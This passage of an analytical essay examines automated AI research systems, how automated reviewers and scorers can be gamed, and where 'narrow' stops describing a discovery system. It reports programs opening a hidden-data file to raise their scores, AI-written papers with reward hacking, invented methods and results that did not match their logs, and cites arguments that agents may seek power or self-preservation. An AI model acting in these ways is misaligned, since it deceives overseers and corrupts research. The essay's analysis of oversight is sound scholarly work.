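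Even with all the material, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed 22% of the flawed ones. Logs and code make an audit possible, but someone still needed to check this model's findings. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

### When the review also guides the revisions

A review can measure the quality of a finished paper or guide a system's changes. Using reviews for both makes the final score less informative, as happens when a model judge guides a search and then grades its results.

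Repeated reviews also give a weak paper more chances to pass. If it has a 52% chance of passing each review, and the verdicts are independent, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one of three. Real verdicts on successive drafts are not independent, but a system that revises until it gets a high score still benefits from the reviewer's mistakes.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of this because it uses two automated reviewers. The system, built mainly at Google Cloud, starts from a problem that people supply, in this case beating the method in each of 107 published machine learning papers. It looks for weaknesses in the existing method, tests new ideas on part of the benchmark and then on all of it, runs ablations and writes a draft.

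An automated reviewer called ScholarPeer then scores the draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, the system plans and runs further experiments to answer the criticisms, then revises the paper. A separate model can also send the method back for more work. Each paper takes two to three days and costs about $3,800.

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%. The paper's abstract also reports that its papers received higher average ratings than human papers from two automated reviewers, ScholarPeer, which guided the revisions, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system never encountered.

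| Source of the problems | ScholarPeer, human papers | ScholarPeer, ScientistTwo | Stanford reviewer, human papers | Stanford reviewer, ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

On the ICLR problems, ScientistTwo leads by 0.2 points with either reviewer. On the NeurIPS problems, its lead shrinks from 1.1 points with ScholarPeer to 0.1 with the Stanford reviewer. On the ICML spotlights, papers the conference had singled out, it leads by 0.7 with ScholarPeer but trails by 0.4 with the Stanford reviewer. The spotlights make up 64 of the 107 human papers, so the Stanford reviewer's average for all the human papers is about 5.8, slightly above ScientistTwo's 5.7. ScientistTwo's average also leaves out the 21 problems on which it failed, though the human papers were selected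 from successes too.

A breakdown by review round, for the 49 ICML problems that ScientistTwo solved, shows the difference more directly.

| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer's average | Stanford reviewer's average | Share the Stanford reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, which makes sense because the system had run new experiments. The Stanford reviewer's average score rose only slightly, but the number of papers it would accept rose from 24 to 36. In the second round, ScholarPeer's average rose by another 0.7 points while the Stanford reviewer's fell by 0.1. A team with only ScholarPeer's scores would have concluded that the second round helped too.

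Nam and colleagues also checked each paper against its code. The reported scores were reproducible for all 49 papers in the final audit, and the check found no invented references. Without dedicated correction steps, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, one paper contained reward hacking, and 19 of 1,840 references were false. The corrections repaired or removed all of these, although a model both looked for the mismatches between paper and code and guided their repair.

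Reproducible scores don't rule out the selection problem that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found. ScientistTwo adjusts promising methods until they beat the published result on the full benchmark, then picks the best of those that do. If it makes these choices using the same test results it later reports, some of the 25.2% gain is luck, and the audit would reproduce that part too.

The strongest support for ScientistTwo comes from a comparison in which nine experienced reviewers rated 33 of its papers equal overall to human papers from NeurIPS. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks but slightly preferred the human papers' methods. The test is small, with only nine reviewers, but its result is closer to the Stanford reviewer's near-tie than to ScholarPeer's clearly higher ratings for ScientistTwo.

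### Human reviewers disagree too

Human reviewers often disagree, so it would be unfair to compare automated reviewers with perfect human judgement. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted 206 papers, and the other rejected 107 of them. The Automated Reviewer would reject far fewer papers that a conference had accepted, which is an advantage if the goal is to avoid losing good work.

Two human committees make partly different mistakes, so a second opinion can correct the first. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews come from the same model and prompt, so if one overrates a certain kind of paper, the others are likely to as well. A pipeline can also submit hundreds of drafts to its own reviewer to find out what scores well, which a human author can't easily do with a committee.

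*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of review on one large collection of papers. Its pipeline wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Volunteer experts with access to the code, logs and raw results wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The experts' scores averaged 3.23 on a scale where 6 means acceptance, while the Stanford reviewer's averaged 5.00.

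Although the automated Stanford reviewer gave higher scores overall, only 1.8% of the papers reached its acceptance threshold of 6, compared with 11.4% with the experts. Most of the papers that passed with the experts had only one expert review. Of the 95 papers with at least two, only two averaged 6, which is close to the automated figure. Very few papers therefore met the threshold under either kind of review, but the automated reviewer scored the rest much higher. That difference matters if a pipeline uses the scores to choose between drafts that are all below the threshold.

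The experts often disagreed. They gave identical ratings to only 28% of the papers with more than one review, and in 4% of cases one expert gave a 0 and another a 6. They also reported integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers, including invented methods and results that didn't match the logs. Averaging opinions of the text would not reveal these problems.

Some tests avoid the noise of peer review by using questions with known answers. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a system called Albert that experiments in virtual worlds with made-up laws of nature. Albert submits a theory when it judges the work complete, or after 24 hours. Other models then compare the theory with the world's five or so hidden rules, and people check many of the results. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, but never more than three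 in the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

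## At which step does "narrow" stop describing the system?

Even a pipeline that reviews its own papers leaves some choices to people, who name the field and decide what to submit. Whether such a system still counts as narrow depends on what the word requires. The narrow-system framing amounts to a short argument:

1. A system is narrow if what it optimizes is bounded.
2. A human-written scorer bounds what a system optimizes.
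3. Therefore, a search loop with a human-written scorer is narrow, whatever its proposer can do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject either the definition of "narrow" or the claim about scorers. Both have weaknesses even when people still make all the choices.

### A fixed objective can still be very broad

The claim about scorers is true of the 50-vertex graph problem. The scorer never changes, it evaluates only a graph, and no legal graph can score above 175. But suppose a person writes a one-line scorer that returns a company's bank balance, and the system can't edit it. An agent could raise the balance by selling a better product, taking out a loan or stealing. This scorer fixes the objective but hardly limits how the agent might pursue it.

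A different problem with the definition is that a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent with a harmless-looking goal may adopt dangerous subgoals, such as gaining power or preserving itself. They think an AI system needs three properties to pose such a danger: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to it). A scorer supplies a goal, but it doesn't make the proposer less intelligent or take away any of its tools.

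Discovery systems have already shown a much milder version of this. In the workload-balancing task that Farahbakhsh and colleagues audited, programs opened a file of hidden data because doing so raised their scores. The objective was bounded, but the programs used methods its designers had not intended.

Designers can limit those methods separately. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Eureka, builds a discovery system from general-purpose coding agents that can run commands, search the web and choose their own research strategies. A person supplies the problem and a hidden evaluation script. The agents can submit solutions for scoring but can't read or change the script. Each run happens in an isolated container, and agents working in parallel can't copy from each other during a round.

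EurekAgent reached 2.635999 on the 26-circle packing problem, beating the previous best AI result of 2.635986, for less than $11 in model usage. It also set records on two other mathematics problems and on a task that involved writing fast code for graphics chips. People wrote the scorer in each case, but the environment that Xin and colleagues built around the scorer imposed most of the restrictions on the agents.

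### What each handover does to the argument

When a model's rating is used as the score, people may still write the criteria, but nobody writes the function that turns a candidate into a number. In Co-Scientist's tournament, Gemini's preferences between hypotheses determine what counts as "novel" and "plausible". This weakens the claim about scorers, but only partly in a system like ASI-Arch, where the model's rating makes up a third of the score.

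Eureka, Janus and HASE let a model write or edit scoring code, so the claim about human-written scorers no longer covers the whole search. But people still chose a test that the model can't edit, and that test determines which scorers or solutions succeed. Replacing "human-written scorer" with "outside check" in the second premise therefore leaves the argument about as strong as before.

SAGA is harder to call narrow because its objectives change between rounds. Each scorer limits what the search optimizes, but only for one round. The written goal stays the same, but in autopilot mode a model chooses which objectives follow from it.

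AutoDiscovery's surprise formula is a fixed objective that applies to almost anything, like the bank balance. It can reward a hypothesis about fish, wages or batteries if the evidence changes the model's belief enough. The dataset limits the search much more than the formula does. AutoDiscovery is therefore a weak counterexample to this trend, even though people wrote its formula.

Automated acceptance after the search has finished doesn't affect either premise, but it removes a person who might have noticed that the scorer was wrong. If the review guides revisions, as in ScientistTwo, the reviewer becomes part of the scoring and has the same effect as any other model judge.

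### Who makes the four choices

| System | Which problem | Which metric | How to score each candidate | Which results to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A person | A person | Fixed code that a person usually writes or checks | A person |
| EurekAgent | A person | A person | A fixed script that the agents can't see | The script ranks solutions, and people can inspect the run |
| ASI-Arch | People | People | Two-thirds measurement, one-third a model's mark | People, after larger training runs |
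| Co-Scientist | A person | People, as criteria in words | A model compares hypotheses in pairs | Experts choose what to test in the laboratory |
| Eureka | People | People | A model writes reward code, and a fixed fitness function ranks the results | The fitness function |
| Janus | People | People | Model-written programs predict the result of a fixed test | The fixed test |
| HASE | People | People | An evaluator that the model can edit | An outside evaluator |
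| SAGA on autopilot | A person, in words | A model | Existing code or code that a model writes | Software selects candidates, and experts choose which to test |
| AutoDiscovery | A person picks the dataset, and a model picks the question | People wrote the surprise formula | The model's change in belief after an experiment | People decide which surprises matter |
| The AI Scientist (2026) | A person names the subfield, and a model picks the question | A model | Model-written code, plus a model's choice between experiments | An automated reviewer, though people choose what to submit |
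| OMNI-EPIC | A model | A model | A success test that a model writes | The success test decides what enters the archive |

The systems don't form a single sequence from narrow to general. SAGA sets its own metrics but works on a problem that a person chose, while AutoDiscovery picks its own questions but uses a formula that people wrote. In OMNI-EPIC, models make all four choices, but it only invents tasks for an agent in a physics simulator, so people could reasonably call it narrow, as they do a chess program.

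### A general proposer from the start

One could draw the line at the start, because the proposer is a general model. Bengio and colleagues come close to this view. They describe narrow AI as having limited intelligence, for example because it was trained on a small dataset for one task. By that standard, AlphaEvolve was never narrow, although they don't apply the standard to it in their discussion of narrow agents.

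The best argument for this view is that the model keeps its other abilities while it works on a narrow task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that the same underlying model can become a very different agent in another environment or with other tools. AlphaEvolve needs only a new evaluation function to switch from graphs to data centres, whereas DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo can't apply its skills even to closely related games.

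Those extra abilities matter when a boundary fails. Tabu search on the graph problem can only add or remove edges, so it cannot open a hidden file. A language model can write code that opens one, and the workload programs did open one.

The best objection is that this classifies a system by its parts instead of by what it does. Tabu search and AlphaEvolve can produce the same graph when given the same graph problem and score. This classification would also put FunSearch, with its single short function, in the same category as a pipeline that picks a topic and writes a paper.

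Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, describe FunSearch and Eureka as focused on specific domains, even though both contain general models. Conversely, Anthony Aguirre argues that a system can be broader than its parts. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that people could combine limited components into a highly general and capable system.

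This objection is convincing as long as the boundary holds. Calling AlphaEvolve general from the start is more useful as a warning about what it could do if the boundary failed or someone replaced the evaluator.

### A criterion that can change during the run

"Narrow" could also stop describing the system later, at the step where it can change its criterion during a run without an outside check. Before that step, a person can read the scorer at the start of a run and know what will count as success at the end.

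Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a related argument about safety. Classical work on alignment assumes that people design an explicit objective. In an open-ended system, which keeps producing new things that an observer can learn from, the objectives can evolve. A safety assessment may therefore become invalid. In their notation, this happens if

E[*L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ′)] ≤ ε, but E[*L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ*)] > ε, where *t* < *t*′ < *t**

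Here *A* is something the system produces, *M*ₜ is what the observer has learned by time *t*, *L* measures misalignment with human values, and ε is the highest acceptable level. The output at time *t*′ is within that limit, but the later one at *t** isn't. A description of what a system optimizes can go out of date in the same way, though Sheth and colleagues don't use this condition to define "narrow".

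Small revisions can add up to a large change. Suppose each new objective reverses the order of 5% of all pairs of candidates. After ten revisions, the ranking could differ from the original on half of all pairs. After 20, it could be completely reversed. Someone who compared each objective only with the previous one would never see a change of more than 5%. An outside check can reveal the drift because it doesn't change when the objectives do.

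*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why designers might give up a fixed objective. In ordinary directed search, the score usually directly encodes what the designer wants, whereas in open-ended search it is often a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something valuable. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results.

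Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies trying to develop a new technology. In one, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they share, which slows progress. In the other, scientists explore and publish freely, which leads to more discoveries but also to dangerous ones. They leave open how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk. The same trade-off arises on a smaller scale in SAGA, because a planner that is free to correct a bad objective can also replace a good one.

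The main objection is that a criterion can change a great deal without the system becoming broader. An antibiotic search may start rewarding metabolic stability, but it still produces only molecules. Conversely, the bank-balance scorer never changes, yet few people would call an agent that pursues it narrow. This line reflects how much control people have over the objective, and is a poor guide to the range of things the system can do.

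Whether "narrow" still describes a system also depends on how good the outside check is and when it happens. Zitnik notes that in mathematics and program search, verification requires almost no resources and is often available as soon as a candidate exists. In biomedicine, the same kind of planner might wait months for a result. The same software could therefore count as narrow in one field but not in the other.

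### A system that picks its own problems

People usually decide what a tool is for, so it seems natural to stop calling a system narrow once it decides that itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the complexity of an agent's goals from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets a 2 because it pursues one goal through a long sequence of moves and can't form goals outside Go. Only agents that can also generate their own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives get a 5.

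*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar boundary between the second and third of its four levels of autonomy. At level 2, an AI system carries out parts of a research project, but people supply the initial hypothesis. At level 3, it forms and revises its own hypotheses, while people set broad directions and evaluate the discoveries. However, the paper doesn't present this boundary as the end of narrow AI.

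The best argument for drawing the line here is that whoever picks the problem decides what the effort is for. In the chapter from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that human control requires people to be closely involved and not to delegate important decisions to the AI. Choosing what to investigate is plausibly one of those decisions.

Programs have chosen problems within tiny domains for decades. In 1976, Lenat's AM chose which mathematical concepts to explore, but it could do nothing else. Hughes and colleagues give the modern example of AdA, an agent that learned from 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated 3D world. An automatic curriculum favoured the tasks with the most learning potential. After about a month of training, AdA's new abilities began to level off, partly because the world offered too little variety.

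Conversely, EurekAgent never picks its own problem but works on mathematics, GPU code and machine learning. Picking problems is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a broad range of abilities.

People and models often share the choice of problem. For example, a person names a field, and the system chooses a question within it. Wei and colleagues list Co-Scientist as an example of level 3, even though a scientist gives it the research goal. A line based on who chose the problem would have to specify how detailed a person's instructions must be before that person counts as having chosen it.

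### No line at all

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree. An agent masters one task at level 1, a group of closely related tasks at level 2, and every kind of human cognitive work at level 5. They rate generality separately from autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy (an agent's ability to affect its environment).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
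|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The best argument for using degrees is that a single label hides important differences. Waymo's car has low generality, but it acts in the physical world with little human control, and its mistakes may be irreversible. It is fair to call the car narrow, but that label is little help in deciding how much oversight it needs.

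It also helps to rate discovery systems separately on how broad their subject is, who sets their objectives, and how open-ended they are. Two searches for antibiotics could be equally narrow in subject even if a person sets the objectives in one and a model sets them in the other. A system can also be open-ended within a narrow subject. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that people could learn from, although all of them were for playing Go.

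The best objection is that people often need a yes-or-no answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that generality can help decide whether governance measures should apply to one domain or more broadly, but someone then has to choose a cut-off. The rating also depends on what counts as the system. One AlphaEvolve run on one graph problem would rate low, while the commercial service, which accepts any suitable evaluator, would rate much higher.

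Properties that vary by degree can still have a threshold. The *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre would allow systems with one or two of these properties, with more precautions for two. He would not allow systems with all three at or above top human levels. Handing over the four choices mainly increases autonomy. A discovery system could become much more autonomous without becoming more general, so a warning about the handover doesn't have to depend on the word "narrow".

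### A proof checker that accepts any theorem

Mathematics is a hard case because its outside check is so reliable. In a proof language such as Lean, a program written by people checks every step of a proof. It applies the same rules to every proof, so an invalid step fails however convincing it looks.

The checker doesn't limit the subject, though. It can verify a theorem about prime numbers, shapes or quantum fields. It also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. If the score were the number of verified theorems, a system could keep raising it forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on. Those results would be useless even though the objective was fixed, human-written and impossible to fake.

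The goal comes from the formal statement that the system has to prove, and a small mistake there can change everything. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Two formal statements might be:

- For every *n*, there is a *p* such that *p* > *n* and *p* is prime.
- For every *n*, there is a *p* such that *p* > *n* or *p* is prime.

The version with "and" is the real theorem. The version with "or" is trivial, because *p* = 2 works for every *n*, but a proof checker will accept a correct proof of either.

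A much harder version of this problem arose with OpenAI's October 2026 computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts, who withheld it from the public while they checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on the review in a series of statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. In early November, they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

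The committee found that OpenAI's first version of the formal statement fell slightly short, because proving it would not have shown that the resulting theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but that it is harder to determine whether it proves the announced theorem. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on, which a proof checker doesn't test.

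Lean verified the proof, and people verified the statement. If a person writes the statement and a system searches for a proof, the search has a bounded goal even if the proof draws on many areas of mathematics. If the system writes its own statements, it is picking its own problems. Lean is equally reliable in both cases, so an outside check can be close to perfect without limiting what a system works on.

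### One drug task and one dataset

In SAGA's antibiotic run on autopilot, a human sets the goal and the subject is limited, but the objectives can change without an outside check. The system counts as narrow if the test is who picks the problem, but not if the test is whether the criteria can change.

Both verdicts are partly right. The run can only produce molecules, and a person asked for antibiotics, but that person couldn't have said at the start which properties the final score would reward. Restricting the run to molecules also provides less protection than it may seem to. SAGA's planner gives each objective a direction, so an error that changed "minimize toxicity" to "maximize toxicity" would make the search favor toxic molecules without taking it outside its domain.

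The answer also depends on whether "SAGA" means this run or the whole framework. One run can be narrow even though the framework isn't, since Du and colleagues used the same framework for antibiotics, nanobodies, magnets, DNA sequences and chemical plants.

When AutoDiscovery is given one dataset, it is narrow if the test is whether its criteria change, because its surprise formula stays fixed. It is not narrow if the test is whether people choose the problem, because nobody tells it what to investigate. It can generate a huge number of questions, but if the dataset contains only measurements of lakes and fish, all of them will be about lakes and fish.

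The newer version takes earlier discoveries into account, so a hypothesis that would have earned a reward early in the run may earn none later under the same rule. A changing score is therefore not enough to show that the objective has changed.

### A scorer that nobody has read

Suppose a user asks AlphaEvolve's chat assistant to write an evaluator for the 50-vertex graph problem and starts the run without reading the code. The user chose the problem, and the evaluator stays fixed, but it would be odd to say that a person had bounded what the search optimizes, since nobody knows what the code rewards.

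If an expert happened to write exactly the same scorer code as a model, AlphaEvolve would run the same search. So who wrote the scorer can't matter if "narrow" describes only how the system behaves. But if the word also means that people control the objective, it matters whether anyone knows what the scorer does.

The user could find out a lot without reading the code by scoring a few graphs with known answers. This might show, for example, that the assistant forgot to count four-cycles.

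| Test graph on 50 vertices | Correct score | Score from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| One vertex joined to the other 49 | 49 | 49 |
| The Hoffman–Singleton graph | 175 | 175 |
| The Hoffman–Singleton graph plus one edge | 169 | 175 |
| Two groups of 25, with every edge between them | −89,375 | 625 |

The star-shaped graph and the Hoffman–Singleton graph wouldn't reveal the mistake, because neither contains a four-cycle, but the other two graphs would. A user who tried only legal graphs could therefore conclude that the scorer worked. Testing illegal graphs too would catch the error before the search exploited it.

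This suggests that human authorship is the wrong requirement, because an expert can write a faulty scorer and a model can write a correct one that a person then tests. But a few tests can't rule out every error, so "human-specified" overstates the user's role if they only wrote a request and started the system.

### Three limits behind one word

A well-built AlphaEvolve run has a bounded domain, a goal that people chose, and an outside check on the results. The hard cases have some of these without the others.

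| Case | Bounded domain? | Did people choose the goal? | Outside check during the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on the graph problem, with a tested scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that maximizes a bank balance | No | Yes | Yes, the bank's records |
| A prover that writes its own theorems | No, except that it must be mathematics | No | Yes, for validity |
| SAGA on autopilot, designing antibiotics | Yes | Yes, but a model sets the objectives | No, laboratory tests come afterwards |
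| AutoDiscovery on one dataset | Yes | Only the dataset and the surprise formula | Partly, because the data are fixed but a model writes the tests |
| AlphaEvolve with an unread scorer | Yes | Yes, in words | None on the scorer |
| OMNI-EPIC | Yes, a simulator | No | Partly, because the physics is fixed but a model writes the success test |

Researchers who call AlphaGo narrow mean that it works in one domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it as narrow because it only plays Go, and Hughes and colleagues do so because it can't combine ideas from different fields. Bengio and colleagues use "narrow" mainly for a model with limited knowledge or ability, and treat restricting its actions to one domain as an additional safeguard. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre calls AlphaGo both narrow and very controllable, treating its range as separate from human control.

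"Narrow" can mean that a system works in a bounded domain, as AlphaGo does, but the narrow-system framing relies on people having chosen and fixed the goal. In the graph problem, both conditions hold, so the difference has no practical effect. When SAGA runs on autopilot, its work on antibiotics still has a bounded domain, but people no longer fix what it optimizes.

Under the framing as stated, the best place to draw the line is therefore where a system can revise its objectives during a run without an outside check. The framing already fits less well when a model judge supplies the whole score, because people choose the wording but not how the model applies it. It can still fit when a model writes the scoring code, provided the final results must pass a sound outside check. If "narrow" means only that a system works in one domain, a system can stay narrow through every handover, and even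 OMNI-EPIC qualifies. Anyone who calls a system narrow should say which meaning they intend. "Designs only antibiotics" and "pursues only objectives that people wrote" are both easy to check, but only the first is true of SAGA on autopilot.
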